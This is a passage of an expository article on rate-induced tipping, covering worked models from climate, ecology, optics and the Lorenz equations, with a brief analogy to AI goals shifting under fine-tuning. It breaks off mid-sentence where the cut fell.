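# Rate-induced tipping: how a system loses a stable state that still exists

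## Three kinds of tipping, and what it means to track a moving stable state

In rate-induced tipping, a system loses a stable state because outside conditions change too fast. The stable state still exists, but it shifts as conditions change, and a system that cannot shift as quickly ends up in a different state. Mathematicians and climate scientists have studied the idea under roughly this name since about 2011, mostly in relation to the climate, but in principle it applies to anything that has to keep up with changing conditions.

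A steel ball on a slightly tilted tray coated with honey can demonstrate rate-induced tipping. A magnet held against the underside of the tray keeps the ball partway up the slope. If the magnet moves uphill slowly, the ball follows a little behind it. If the magnet moves fast, the honey drags on the ball and the gap widens. The magnet's pull weakens with distance, so the ball slides down to the lower rim. If the magnet had stopped anywhere along the route, it would have held a ball placed beside it.

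Physicists do much the same with optical tweezers, which hold a microscopic particle in place with a focused laser beam. Bui, Stilgoe and colleagues (2014), in *Optical tweezers escape forces*, trapped plastic beads a few thousandths of a millimetre across and moved the surrounding liquid past them at a steadily rising speed. At first each bead sat off-centre by a distance roughly proportional to the speed. Then it passed the point where the beam pulls hardest, and the liquid carried it off. The force needed to free a bead could vary by 30% or more with its route out of the trap, which depended on how quickly the speed rose.

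### The vocabulary

The *state* of a system is whatever describes it at a given moment, which here is the ball's position on the tray. The *external input* is what changes from outside, here the magnet's position. The *frozen system* is the system with the input held at its present value, as if the magnet had stopped. It has an *attractor* near the magnet, a resting place to which the ball returns from nearby. The attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting positions from which the ball ends up there. The lower rim of the tray is a second attractor. A *threshold* lies between the two, some way downhill of the magnet, where the magnet's pull, which weakens with distance, exactly balances gravity. A ball slightly above the threshold creeps back to the magnet, and a ball slightly below it slides away.

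When the magnet moves, the attractor, the basin and the threshold all move with it. The *moving stable state* is the attractor followed along its route. The ball *tracks* this state if the ball stays close to it, or at least ends up there.

The moving stable state is a reference point that the ball cannot follow exactly. The forces on the ball cancel there, so a ball sitting at that point would stay still while the magnet moved on. Some lag is therefore normal. Tipping begins when the lag grows large enough to put the ball on the wrong side of the threshold.

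### Bifurcation, noise and rate

Climate researchers already knew of two ways a system can leave a stable state when Peter Ashwin, Sebastian Wieczorek, Renato Vitolo and Peter Cox, then all at the University of Exeter, added a third. In their 2011 preprint *Tipping points in open systems*, which appeared in a Royal Society journal in 2012, they named the three B-tipping (bifurcation), N-tipping (noise) and R-tipping (rate).

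In bifurcation-induced tipping, the frozen system's attractor disappears or becomes unstable at some value of the input, called the *critical level*. The angle of the tray is such an input. As you tilt the tray more steeply, the resting place and the threshold approach each other, and at a particular angle they meet and the magnet can no longer hold the ball. You will lose the ball even if you take a year to tilt the tray past that angle. Speed can actually help, because a system can survive a trip past a critical level if the trip is short compared with the system's own response time, as Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) point out in their review of the field, *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*.

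Noise-induced tipping can happen while the input stays constant. The attractor and its basin don't change, but random disturbances eventually push the state across the threshold. This doesn't require a critical input level or a critical rate of change, only some probability of escape per unit of time. Changing the input slowly doesn't prevent this kind of tipping either, because more disturbances occur over a longer period.

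In rate-induced tipping, the attractor remains stable at every value the input takes. Tipping requires only that the attractor moves as the input changes and that a threshold is close enough for the lagging state to reach. Of the three kinds of tipping, this is the only one that can be avoided by changing the input slowly enough. The *critical rate* is the speed of input change at which the system switches from tracking the attractor to tipping.

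Inputs come in different units and rarely change at a constant pace, so "speed" needs a careful definition. Ritchie and colleagues fix the course of the input, including its total size, and vary only how fast it plays out. They write the input as $\lambda(rt)$, where $t$ is time and $r$ is the rate parameter, which works like the playback speed of a film. A critical rate is a value of $r$ at which the outcome changes. A system can have more than one, and some systems tip when the input changes more slowly than a critical rate.

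Some systems have a critical rate but effectively no critical level. In *Rate-Induced Tipping*, Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023) mention type III nerve cells, which adjust to a slow rise in applied voltage up to very high levels but fire when the voltage rises fast enough. *Rate-induced biosphere collapse in the Daisyworld model* (2024) reports the effect in a well-known 1983 model of a planet where two species of daisies regulate the temperature. Both species die out if the incoming sunlight changes too quickly, even within a range where they could survive at any fixed level. A looser example comes from a University College Cork press statement, *Speed of approach to critical levels of climate change* (2023). In it, the mathematician Hassan Alkhayuon recalls that the British electricity grid came close to a blackout in 1990, when a World Cup semi-final went to penalties and viewers then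 switched on the equivalent of a million kettles at once. He says the grid had the capacity but was not prepared for such a sudden surge.

Ashwin and colleagues expect most real tipping events to combine the three kinds. They sketch cases in which changing the input faster suppresses B-tipping, and others in which R-tipping occurs before the input reaches its critical level.

### A planet that can tip in all three ways

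To show that each mechanism works alone, the 2011 paper takes a very simple climate model and runs it under three sets of conditions. Fraedrich devised the model in 1979 and Sutera added noise to it in 1981. The state is one number, the average surface temperature $T$ of an ocean planet, and it obeys

$$c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mu I_0\,(1 - a_2 + b_2T^2) \;-\; e\,\sigma T^4 .$$

The left side is the heat going into a layer of ocean 30 metres deep. The first term on the right is absorbed sunlight, where $I_0$ is the strength of the Sun, $\mu$ scales it up or down, and the bracket is the share the planet does not reflect. That share grows with temperature because a warmer planet has less ice. The last term is the heat the planet radiates away.

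With $\mu$ at its normal value of 1, the model has two equilibria. The upper one is stable, and the lower one is unstable and acts as the threshold. A planet warmer than the threshold returns to the warm state, while a colder one keeps cooling indefinitely, which represents a world covered in ice.

For B-tipping, Ashwin and colleagues dimmed the Sun by letting $\mu$ fall by 0.0004 a year. The two equilibria drew together and merged, and the temperature collapsed. For N-tipping they left every parameter alone and added noise, which in time drove the temperature below the threshold. (Sutera's own estimate for random jumps between the warm and cold states was around 100,000 years.)

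In the R-tipping runs, the Sun stayed constant while the two reflectivity coefficients, $a_2$ and $b_2$, changed smoothly from one pair of values to another, along a route chosen so that the equilibria never came near merging. With the rate parameter at 0.18 per year, the temperature moved away from the stable state and then returned, but at 0.19, about 6% faster, it never returned. The critical rate was about 0.185 per year.

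Solving for the equilibria with the paper's listed coefficients shows why. During the shift, the stable temperature rises from about 292 to about 303 kelvin, while the threshold rises from about 281 to about 294. The threshold therefore ends up about two degrees above the planet's original stable temperature, and a planet that has warmed too little by then is below it. The timescales also fit, since at the critical rate the middle four-fifths of the shift takes about 24 years, close to the ocean's recovery time of about 26 years near the starting state. So this planet freezes during a change that raises its stable temperature. The physics is peculiar and the result is not a forecast, but the model does show that rate-induced tipping needs neither noise nor a vanishing attractor.

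### What slow change guarantees

The same paper has a formula that makes the role of slowness easy to see. Suppose that the frozen system closes the gap to its attractor at a rate $k$, so that a gap of size $g$ shrinks at speed $kg$, and suppose this holds out to some distance $R$, the "tipping radius". If the attractor moves at a steady speed $v$, the gap settles at the size where the two speeds match:

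$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{k}.$$

The system tracks the stable state as long as the lag, $v/k$, is smaller than $R$. The lag is proportional to the speed, so in this model the system always tracks if the speed is low enough.

Here $v$ is the speed of the attractor, not of the input. It is the product of how fast the input changes and how far the attractor shifts per unit of input. If the attractor is very sensitive to the input, it can move quickly even when the input changes slowly. This is why, as Wieczorek and colleagues stress, R-tipping can happen under inputs that change much more slowly than the system recovers.

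Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015) proved the general version in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*. They consider a system $dx/dt = f(x, \Lambda(rt))$ whose input $\Lambda$ starts near one constant level and settles towards another. They assume that the frozen system has a stable resting point along the whole route, and that the rate of return to it never drops below some fixed positive number. Then for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a speed $r_0 > 0$ below which a system that began at the resting point stays within $\varepsilon$ of the moving resting point for all time. If the change is slow enough, the system also ends at the resting point for the final level.

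The proof treats the progress of the input as an extra variable. At speed zero, the resting points then form a continuous curve, and every point near the curve moves towards it at least at the minimum rate. An established theorem implies that a small change to the equations only bends such a curve slightly. Letting the input advance slowly is a small change of this kind, and the system follows the bent curve.

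In this result, close tracking means that the system stays within $\varepsilon$ of the moving stable state throughout, and end-point tracking means that it ends up at the stable state's final position. A system can end-point track even if it strays far from the stable state along the way. Tipping is *irreversible* if the system settles in a different state and stays there. It is *reversible* if the system makes a large excursion and then returns to the stable state it failed to follow.

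Not all definitions of tipping depend on the end point. *Parameter shifts* defines irreversible R-tipping as a failure of end-point tracking, which presupposes an input that eventually levels off. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) instead considers the one solution to which everything that started nearby in the distant past has converged by now. It defines tipping as that solution ceasing to attract nearby ones as time goes on. This definition also covers an input that drifts forever.

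The guarantee establishes that a safe speed $r_0$ exists, but it doesn't give its value and covers only speeds below it. Above $r_0$, the system might tip, or it might track at every speed. For the ball on the tray, you can tell which by comparing how far the magnet moves with the gap between the resting place and the threshold. If the magnet moves less than that gap, even an instantaneous jump leaves the ball inside the new basin, so the ball tracks at every speed. If the magnet moves further, a jump leaves the ball on the wrong side of the threshold while a slow slide brings it along, so there must be at least one critical rate in between.

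*Parameter shifts* proves the first half of that argument for systems with one variable. If the basin at each moment contains every earlier position of the attractor, the system tracks the attractor however fast the input changes. With more variables, this condition does not guarantee tracking. The second half of the argument holds more generally. Ritchie and colleagues call a state *threshold unstable* if, at some later level of the input, the threshold has moved past the state's original position, as happened on the freezing planet. Whenever a state is threshold unstable, some way of varying the input will tip the system.

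### Goals as targets that move

This bears on artificial intelligence because a well-known account of goal-directed systems also uses basins of attraction. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. Examples include a ball in a valley, a tree, and a building site with its builders, who will replace any walls that are removed. Flint notes that the target set is what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, and that every basin has an edge. A system pushed past that edge no longer heads for its target.

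These disturbances act on the state, as when someone moves the ball or the walls. Flint also considers changes to the target. If someone flips a sign in the code of a robot that is taking a ball to the bottom of a valley, the robot will take it to the top instead. He calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a new target. But the change happens in one step, and he asks whether the result is again an optimizing system. He does not ask whether the system's present state lies in the basin of the new target, or whether it matters how fast the target changed.

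One of Flint's examples shows that the rate of change can matter. A program finds the square root of two by gradient descent, taking small steps downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$. Flint observes that you can overwrite the current estimate $x$ with any number while the program runs and it will still arrive at 1.414. This is not quite right, because the function has a second minimum at −1.414, and a modest negative estimate ends up there. Now suppose the whole function slides to the right as the program runs, with minima at $m + 1.414$ and $m - 1.414$, a threshold at $m$, and $m$ increasing. With Flint's step size, an estimate that starts at the upper minimum follows it as long as $m$ grows by less than about 0.0044 per step. If $m$ grows steadily faster than that, the estimate falls behind, crosses the threshold and follows the lower minimum from then on. With $m$ frozen at any moment,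 the slow and fast runs have the same basins and the same resistance to overwriting, so a test of robustness at fixed settings would not tell them apart.

Developers change AI systems in comparable ways when they fine-tune a model on new data or change its instructions, its tools or the people it deals with. If behaviour in line with the intended goal is an attractor, such changes may move it. Evidence that the system recovers well from disturbance at each fixed setting would not show whether it can follow the attractor as it moves. The slow-change guarantee assumes an attractor with a known minimum rate of return, and a critical rate of the kind described here also requires a threshold. Somebody would first have to find and measure these in a trained neural network.

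## A one-variable model with an exact critical rate

The ball on the tray must have a critical rate if the magnet moves far enough, but that argument doesn't give its value. One equation is simple enough to give it exactly. Ashwin and colleagues used it in *Tipping points in open systems* as their first example of rate-induced tipping:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu .$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\lambda$ is the external input, and $\mu$ is a positive number that stays fixed.

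When $\lambda$ is fixed, the right side is zero at $x = -\lambda - \sqrt\mu$ and $x = -\lambda + \sqrt\mu$. It is negative between these points, so $x$ falls towards the lower one, and positive below the lower one, so $x$ rises towards it. The lower point is therefore the stable state and the upper point is the threshold. Above the threshold, $x$ grows to infinity in a finite time. This is unrealistic because the equation describes only the neighbourhood of the stable state and leaves out whatever the system would settle into after losing it.

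Changing $\lambda$ shifts the stable state and the threshold along the $x$ axis by the same amount. If $\lambda$ rises by 3, both move down by 3, and the distance between them remains $2\sqrt\mu$. Small disturbances to the stable state die away at the rate $2\sqrt\mu$ for every $\lambda$. No value of $\lambda$ weakens or removes the stable state, so the model has no critical level of $\lambda$, and any tipping must come from the way $\lambda$ changes over time.

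### Steady drift

Suppose that $\lambda$ rises at a constant speed $r$, so the stable state and the threshold both move down at that speed. It helps to measure the state from the point halfway between them, which moves along with them. This distance is $y = x + \lambda$. The stable state is then always at $y = -\sqrt\mu$, the threshold is always at $y = +\sqrt\mu$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{dx}{dt} + \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = y^2 - \mu + r .$$

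A system that keeps pace has a constant $y$, which requires $y^2 = \mu - r$. If $r$ is less than $\mu$, there are two such values, and the system settles at the lower one, $y = -\sqrt{\mu - r}$. It trails the moving stable state by

$$\text{lag} = \sqrt\mu - \sqrt{\mu - r} .$$

For slow drift, the lag is close to $r/(2\sqrt\mu)$, which is the earlier formula $v/k$ with $v = r$ and $k = 2\sqrt\mu$. As $r$ approaches $\mu$, the lag grows much faster than this approximation. With $\mu = 1$, it is 0.29 at $r = 0.5$, 0.68 at $r = 0.9$, 0.90 at $r = 0.99$ and 1 at $r = 1$. No constant lag is possible when $r$ exceeds $\mu$, so the critical rate is $r = \mu$.

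This is because the system can return towards its stable state only so fast. Its speed of return is $\mu - y^2$, which reaches its maximum, $\mu$, at $y = 0$, halfway between the stable state and the threshold. If the stable state keeps moving away faster than this, it leaves the system behind. Past the halfway point, the return slows as the system falls further behind, though the system would still recover if the drift stopped at that point. The bead in the optical trap escaped in the same way, after it had passed the point where the beam pulled hardest.

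The linear formula overestimates the critical rate in this model if the tipping radius $R$ is the full distance to the threshold, $2\sqrt\mu$. The condition $v/k < R$ then gives a critical rate of $4\mu$, four times too high, because the formula assumes that the pull toward the stable state keeps strengthening with distance. Ashwin and colleagues get the correct rate by using an "effective" radius of $\sqrt\mu/2$, a quarter of the full distance. But they could choose that radius only because they already knew the correct rate, and they warn that in other systems the effective radius may depend on the shape of the basin and the exact path of the input.

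The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. A system that starts at or below the halfway point does not tip at any drift rate below $\mu$. If it starts at $y_0$, between the halfway point and the threshold, the critical rate falls to $\mu - y_0^2$. With $\mu = 1$ and $y_0 = 0.5$, for example, the critical rate is 0.75, so a drift rate of 0.8 tips the system, though it would not have tipped from the stable state.

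In the equation for $y$, the two constant solutions $\pm\sqrt{\mu - r}$ approach each other as $r$ increases, merge at $r = \mu$ and disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, which is also the usual mechanism of bifurcation-induced tipping. The tipping here is different because the frozen system, in which $r$ is set to zero, has no such bifurcation. Its stable state and threshold are $2\sqrt\mu$ apart at every level of $\lambda$. The solutions that disappear at $r = \mu$ are those that move along with the stable state at a fixed distance. Ashwin and colleagues add that $r$, the quantity that causes the bifurcation, does not itself vary in time.

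Just above the critical rate, the system takes a long time to tip. At a speed of 1.01 with $\mu = 1$, a system that starts at the stable state needs about 30 time units to run away, compared with a recovery time of 0.5. It spends most of that time near the halfway point, with a lag that looks almost steady. If the drift stopped after only 10 or 20 time units, the system would therefore return to the stable state, even though the speed had exceeded the critical rate.

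### A shift that stops

Most inputs do not drift forever. A convenient smooth shift of total size $L$ follows

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \rho\,\lambda\,(L - \lambda) .$$

The input creeps away from 0, moves fastest at $L/2$, where its speed is $\rho L^2/4$, and slows down again as it approaches $L$. Doubling $\rho$ plays the same shift twice as fast, so $\rho$ is a rate parameter in the sense of the last section. In the moving coordinate,

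$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - \mu + \rho\lambda(L-\lambda) .$$

The system starts at rest at $y = -\sqrt\mu$, with $\lambda$ near 0. If it tracks, it ends at $y = -\sqrt\mu$ again, and if it tips, $y$ goes to infinity. At the critical rate, it comes to rest on the threshold, $y = +\sqrt\mu$, which is an *edge state*, an unstable state that only the critical trajectory reaches. To find the critical rate, you look for a solution that goes from $y = -\sqrt\mu$ to $y = +\sqrt\mu$.

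The simplest candidate is a straight line in the plane of $\lambda$ and $y$:

$$y = -\sqrt\mu + m\lambda, \qquad m = \frac{2\sqrt\mu}{L} .$$

On this line $y^2 - \mu$ equals $m\lambda(m\lambda - 2\sqrt\mu)$. Since $2\sqrt\mu = mL$, that is $-m^2\lambda(L-\lambda)$. The left side of the equation is $m$ times the speed of the input, or $m\rho\lambda(L-\lambda)$. Every term now contains the factor $\lambda(L-\lambda)$, and cancelling it leaves $m\rho = \rho - m^2$. Hence $\rho = m^2/(1-m)$, or

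$$\rho_c = \frac{4\mu}{L\,(L - 2\sqrt\mu)} .$$

Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, give this result for $\mu = 1$ and credit it to Clare Perryman's 2015 doctoral thesis.

There is only one critical rate for this shift. To see why, divide the equation for $y$ by the speed of the input:

$$\frac{dy}{d\lambda} = 1 - \frac{\mu - y^2}{\rho\lambda(L-\lambda)} .$$

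While the system is between the stable state and the threshold, the fraction is positive and shrinks as $\rho$ grows. A faster shift therefore leaves the system further behind at every level of $\lambda$, and if a shift tips the system, every faster version of it does too.

The values below are for $\mu = 1$. The last column gives the time the input takes, at the critical rate, to cover the middle four-fifths of the shift.

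| Size of shift $L$ | Critical $\rho$ | Peak speed | Time for middle four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 1.02 | 108 |

The critical peak speed is $\mu L/(L - 2\sqrt\mu)$. For a very long shift it is close to $\mu$, the limit for steady drift. For shorter shifts it is higher, because the input's speed exceeds $\mu$ only briefly. Ritchie and Sieber give an example with $L = 6$ and $\rho = 0.14$. The input's speed peaks at 1.26 but stays above $\mu = 1$ for only about 2.3 time units. At a constant speed of 1.26, the system would need about 4.3 time units to get from the stable state to the threshold. The system therefore starts to escape but returns when the input slows down.

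They also extend the result beyond this model. For long, gentle shifts in a wide class of systems, the critical peak speed is the steady-drift limit plus a correction proportional to $\varepsilon$, the peak speed divided by the size of the shift. In the present model the formula reads

$$r_c \approx \mu + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{-\mu\,\Gamma''}{2}} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the speed of the input as a fraction of its peak, written as a function of how much of the shift is complete, and $\Gamma''$ is its second derivative at the peak. If the speed has a sharp peak, $\Gamma''$ is large and negative, and the system can survive a higher peak. For the smooth shift above, $\Gamma'' = -8$ and the formula gives $\mu + 2\sqrt\mu\,\varepsilon$, which happens to be exact.

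For short shifts, the critical rate depends strongly on the shift's profile. If $\lambda$ rises by 4 at a constant speed and then stops abruptly, the critical speed is about 1.52, whereas a smooth shift of the same size can reach a peak speed of 2 before the system tips. The critical rate therefore depends on both the system and how the input changes over time, and a single "maximum safe speed" for all inputs would be either wrong or very cautious.

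Ashwin and colleagues do not give the formula for $\rho_c$ in *Tipping points in open systems*, but their freezing planet provides a test of it. Take the square of the temperature, $X = T^2$, as the state. The planet's equation then becomes

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = k\left[D - (X - m)^2\right],$$

where $m$ is now the midpoint between the two equilibria, $2\sqrt D$ is the distance between them and $k$ is proportional to $T$. This is the one-variable model turned upside down, with $-X$ as the state, $m$ as the input and $D$ in the place of $\mu$. The factor $k$ is not quite constant, but the temperature changes by less than 1% along the critical trajectory, so little is lost by treating it as constant. In that paper $\rho$ multiplies a shift scaled to size 1, and the formula becomes $\rho_c = 4kD/(\Delta m - 2\sqrt D)$, where $\Delta m$ is the distance the midpoint moves. With the paper's coefficients,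 $\Delta m$ is about 7,040 and $2\sqrt D$ about 5,860, both in square kelvins. The predicted critical rate is about 0.19 per year, and the simulations put it at about 0.185.

### When no speed is dangerous

The formula for $\rho_c$ gives no positive value if $L$ is smaller than $2\sqrt\mu$, the width of the gap between the stable state and the threshold. As with the ball on the tray, no speed can tip a system whose stable state moves less than that width. Even an instant jump only takes $y$ from $-\sqrt\mu$ to $L - \sqrt\mu$, which is still below the threshold.

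If $L$ is larger, the original state is threshold unstable. Ritchie and colleagues call it *basin unstable* when, as here, the threshold is a basin boundary, so the old stable state lies outside the new basin of attraction. With the input frozen, you can compare the old position of the stable state with the new position of the threshold to find out whether a dangerous speed exists, but not its value.

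A guarantee of safety takes a little more, because an input may rise and fall several times on its way. In *Parameter shifts*, Ashwin and colleagues consider the whole path of the stable state. If $X(u)$ is its position at stage $u$ of the shift, and $\mathbb B(v)$ is its basin at stage $v$, the path is *forward basin stable* if

$$\overline{\{X(u) : u < v\}} \subset \mathbb B(v) \quad \text{for every } v .$$

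This is the earlier condition that the basin must always contain every past position of the stable state (the bar adds any limiting positions). By the theorem, it guarantees end-point tracking at every rate $r > 0$ in a system with one variable.

With one variable, the reason is easy to see. The system starts inside the stretch of the line that the stable state has covered so far. If it reaches the upper end of this stretch, the stable state is at or below it, and because the system is in the basin, it moves down or stays put. The reverse holds at the lower end. So the system never leaves the stretch, which always lies inside the basin, and when the input settles down the system converges to the stable state. This argument works only with one variable, because with two or more the system can leave the stretch sideways, as sometimes happens in the Lorenz system, discussed later.

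By the theorem, the system in this model does not tip, however fast $\lambda$ changes, as long as $\lambda$ never rises by $2\sqrt\mu$ or more from an earlier level. Falls in $\lambda$ do not cause tipping, since they move the stable state up and the threshold away.

The freezing planet is a less obvious example. If only one of its two reflectivity coefficients changes, and the planet keeps its two equilibria, the same temperature always lies between the stable state and the threshold, so the planet tracks the stable state however fast the coefficient changes. The threshold can move past the old stable temperature only if both coefficients change together. A study that varied them one at a time would therefore find no rate-induced tipping.

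Ashwin and colleagues also prove that, for any stable starting point, shifts within a small enough range of the input can't cause irreversible rate-induced tipping. Neither can shifts along a segment of the path close enough to a fold. There, the stable state and the threshold move in opposite directions as the input changes, so the threshold can't overtake earlier positions of the stable state.

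When forward basin stability fails, the theorem's conclusion depends on where along the shift it fails. If the original stable state lies in the basin of a different attractor at the final level of the input, running the same shift fast enough can tip the system. If an earlier position of the stable state lies in the basin of a different attractor only at some intermediate stage, the theorem guarantees only that some retiming of the input, fast through the dangerous part and slow elsewhere, will tip the system. Speeding up the whole shift evenly may not. The simplest examples are inputs that turn back.

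### Inputs that turn back

Take $\mu = 1$ and let $\lambda$ jump from 0 to 4. The stable state moves from $-1$ to $-5$ and the threshold from $1$ to $-3$. The system is still at $-1$, above the new threshold, and begins to run away. Now let $\lambda$ jump back to 0. The threshold returns to 1, so the system recovers if it has not yet passed that point. The time it takes to get there is

$$\int_3^5 \frac{dy}{y^2 - 1} = \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac43 \approx 0.144 .$$

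A jump of 4 is therefore harmless if it is undone within about 0.144 time units. For a jump of any size $L$ above $2\sqrt\mu$, the time limit is $\frac{1}{2\sqrt\mu}\ln\frac{L^2}{L^2-4\mu}$. It shrinks quickly as the jump grows, to about 0.02 for a jump of 10.

Next, let $\lambda$ rise to 4 at a constant speed and immediately come back down at the same speed. Solving the equation for the two legs gives two critical speeds, about 1.71 and 14.2. Between them the system tips, because the reversal comes too late. It does not tip below 1.71, nor above 14.2, where the excursion ends before the system has moved far. Without the reversal, it would tip at any speed above 1.52, so turning back prevents tipping between 1.52 and 1.71 and above 14.2.

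Ritchie and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that also has a critical level:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x\left[(x - A - s\lambda)^2 + \lambda\right] .$$

The bracket is a parabola as before, but the input now moves the stable state and the threshold by an amount that depends on the tilt $s$, and also brings them closer together until they merge in a fold at $\lambda = 0$. The factor $x$ adds a second stable state at $x = 0$, which the system falls to if it tips. With $s = 4$, $A = 3.2$ and a start at $\lambda = -0.5$, the original state becomes basin unstable once the input has risen by about 0.29, and the fold occurs at a rise of 0.5. When the input rose by 0.4 and stayed there, the system tracked the original state at a rate parameter of 1 and tipped at 3.

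They then sent the input up to a peak and back in a smooth, symmetric pulse. For some peaks just short of the fold there are two critical rates, as in the calculation above. For peaks slightly beyond the fold there can be three. A very slow pulse tips the system because the stable state vanishes for too long. A faster pulse crosses the fold and returns in time. A still faster one also returns in time, but it approaches the fold so quickly that the system can't keep up and tips. A very fast pulse is over before the system reacts. So in this case, if one speed is safe and a higher speed is not, you can't infer what happens at speeds outside that range.

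In their model of an electrical power grid, demand rises and falls back without reaching the critical level, and the outcome depends on how fast this pulse is. The slowest of their three pulses causes a permanent blackout. With a pulse 2.6 times as fast, the voltage drops for a while and then recovers slowly. The fastest pulse, eight times the speed of the slowest, causes no noticeable disruption. The model is conceptual and the pulses are idealised, so the ratios are not a guide to running a real grid.

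A system can have several critical rates even when the input only increases. *Parameter shifts* contains an example in which $\lambda$ rises from $-1$ to $1$ while the stable state climbs to a peak and comes down again. A second stable state appears along the way, with a threshold between the two. For the middle part of the shift, this threshold lies above the system's starting position. In a slow shift, the system follows the first stable state over the peak. A very fast shift ends before the system has moved much, and by then the threshold has dropped below the system. At intermediate rates, the system can't keep up with the first stable state as it climbs, but the shift lasts long enough for the system to move towards the second stable state, where it ends up.

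Reversing a shift can also cause tipping. Ritchie and colleagues call this *return tipping*, a term from earlier work by O'Keeffe and Wieczorek. In the simple model with $\mu = 1$, if the system starts at rest, $\lambda$ can be lowered by 4 at any speed without causing tipping. But if $\lambda$ then rises back to its original value along the smooth course above with $\rho$ greater than 0.5, the system tips, even though it had been stable at that value.

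Reversing the input as quickly as possible, the natural response when a system seems to be approaching a critical level, can itself cause tipping. In their tilted model with $s = -4$ and $A = 1.5$, Ritchie and colleagues start the system close to the fold, at $\lambda = -0.1$, and pull the input back to $-0.5$. The frozen system becomes safer throughout, as the gap between the stable state and the threshold grows from about 0.63 to 1.41. But the stable state also moves, from about 2.2 to 4.2, and the threshold ends at about 2.8, above where the system started. With a rate parameter of 1, the system tracks the moving stable state, but with 3 it falls to the other state. Whether a fast reversal is dangerous depends on the direction in which the stable state moves, which you can't determine from the distance to the critical level.

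### A population with a moving threshold

Exact answers are also possible for an equation with a direct ecological meaning. Many populations shrink if they become too sparse, for instance because individuals have trouble finding mates. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. The usual equation for it has stable states at zero and at the carrying capacity $K$, with a threshold $a$ in between, but it has no explicit solution. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, replaces some of its terms with logarithms:

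$$\frac{dX}{dt} = rX\,(\ln K - \ln X)(\ln X - \ln a_t) .$$

Here $X$ is the population, $r$ is its growth rate (not the rate of change of the input) and $a_t$ is the threshold, which may change with time in any continuous way as long as it stays between 0 and $K$. The stable states are the same as in the usual equation. The advantage appears when you write the equation in terms of $W = 1/(\ln K - \ln X)$, which gives

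$$\frac{dW}{dt} = r\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{a_t}\right)W - r .$$

This is linear in $W$, and a standard method solves it for any course of the threshold. The population dies out in a finite time if and only if

$$r\int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-r\int_0^s \ln\frac{K}{a_u}\,du\right)ds \;>\; \frac{1}{\ln K - \ln X_0} ,$$

where $X_0$ is the starting population. The left side depends only on the history of the threshold and the right side only on the start. As Yoshioka points out, what decides extinction is the accumulated effect of the threshold, so its level at any single moment is not enough to tell. If the threshold rises all the time and the population starts above it, meeting the condition amounts to rate-induced tipping.

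In one computed example, with $r = K = 1$, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9 around time 1, and most of the rise takes less than half a time unit. A population that starts at 0.12, just above the threshold, dies out at about time 1.6. One that starts at 0.40, four times the initial threshold, dies out at about time 9. Both would have grown to the carrying capacity if the threshold had stayed at 0.1. As a proof of concept, Yoshioka uses the model to reproduce the rise and fall in membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives between 1963 and 2023.

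Unlike in the other models, the stable states at 0 and $K$ never move, and only the threshold does. A population that has already reached $K$ can't tip, however fast the threshold rises, because the threshold always stays below $K$. But a population that is still growing towards $K$, for example while recovering from an earlier loss, can die out if the threshold overtakes it.

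## The Lorenz system and others where a safe-looking path does not guarantee tracking

With one variable, you can rule out tipping by checking that the basin of attraction always contains every earlier position of the stable state. Most real systems have more than one variable. In *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, Kiers and Jones (2018) found that the part of the one-variable theorem that predicts tipping still holds for these systems, but passing the basin check no longer guarantees that they won't tip.

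The prediction applies when the stable state's position at one stage of the shift lies in another attractor's basin at a later stage. If the input changes fast enough between the two stages, the system hardly moves in that time and ends up in the other basin, however many variables it has.

### Tipping in the Lorenz equations

Kiers and Jones apply the result to the equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below:

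$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac83 z .$$

Here $x$ is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction. The variables $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences, and $\rho$, the strength of the heating, is the external input. The equations are famous for chaos, but for $\rho$ between 15 and 23 they have no chaotic attractor. They have two stable states, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in which the fluid turns steadily one way or the other. Both states have $z = \rho - 1$, and they differ only in the sign of $x = y = \pm\sqrt{8(\rho-1)/3}$.

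As $\rho$ rises from 15 to 23, $C_1$ moves from about $(6.1, 6.1, 14)$ to $(7.7, 7.7, 22)$. Kiers and Jones raised $\rho$ smoothly along $\rho = 19 + 4\tanh(rt)$. With $r = 13$ the system tracked $C_1$, but with $r = 15$ it ended at $C_2$, where the fluid turns the other way. They had already shown that this could happen by simulating the system with $\rho$ fixed at 22.9. When it started from the position of $C_1$ at $\rho = 15.1$, it went to $C_2$.

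The system can cross to the other side even though the old position of $C_1$ is only about 8 units from its new position and about 21 from $C_2$. At the old position with $\rho = 23$, $x$ and $z$ are momentarily constant while $y$ rises at a rate of 49. The new position lies mostly in the $z$ direction, so the system sets off at about 79 degrees to the straight line towards it. It then swings around, and the swing can carry it across. At $r = 13$, the middle four-fifths of the shift takes about 0.17 time units, roughly a quarter of the time the system needs for one swing around $C_1$ at the final heating.

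### Inside the basin at every stage, and still lost

In the Lorenz example, the old stable state ends up in the wrong basin, so the comparison of positions gives a correct warning. Kiers and Jones also constructed a two-variable system in which it gives none. With $u = x - \lambda$, the system is

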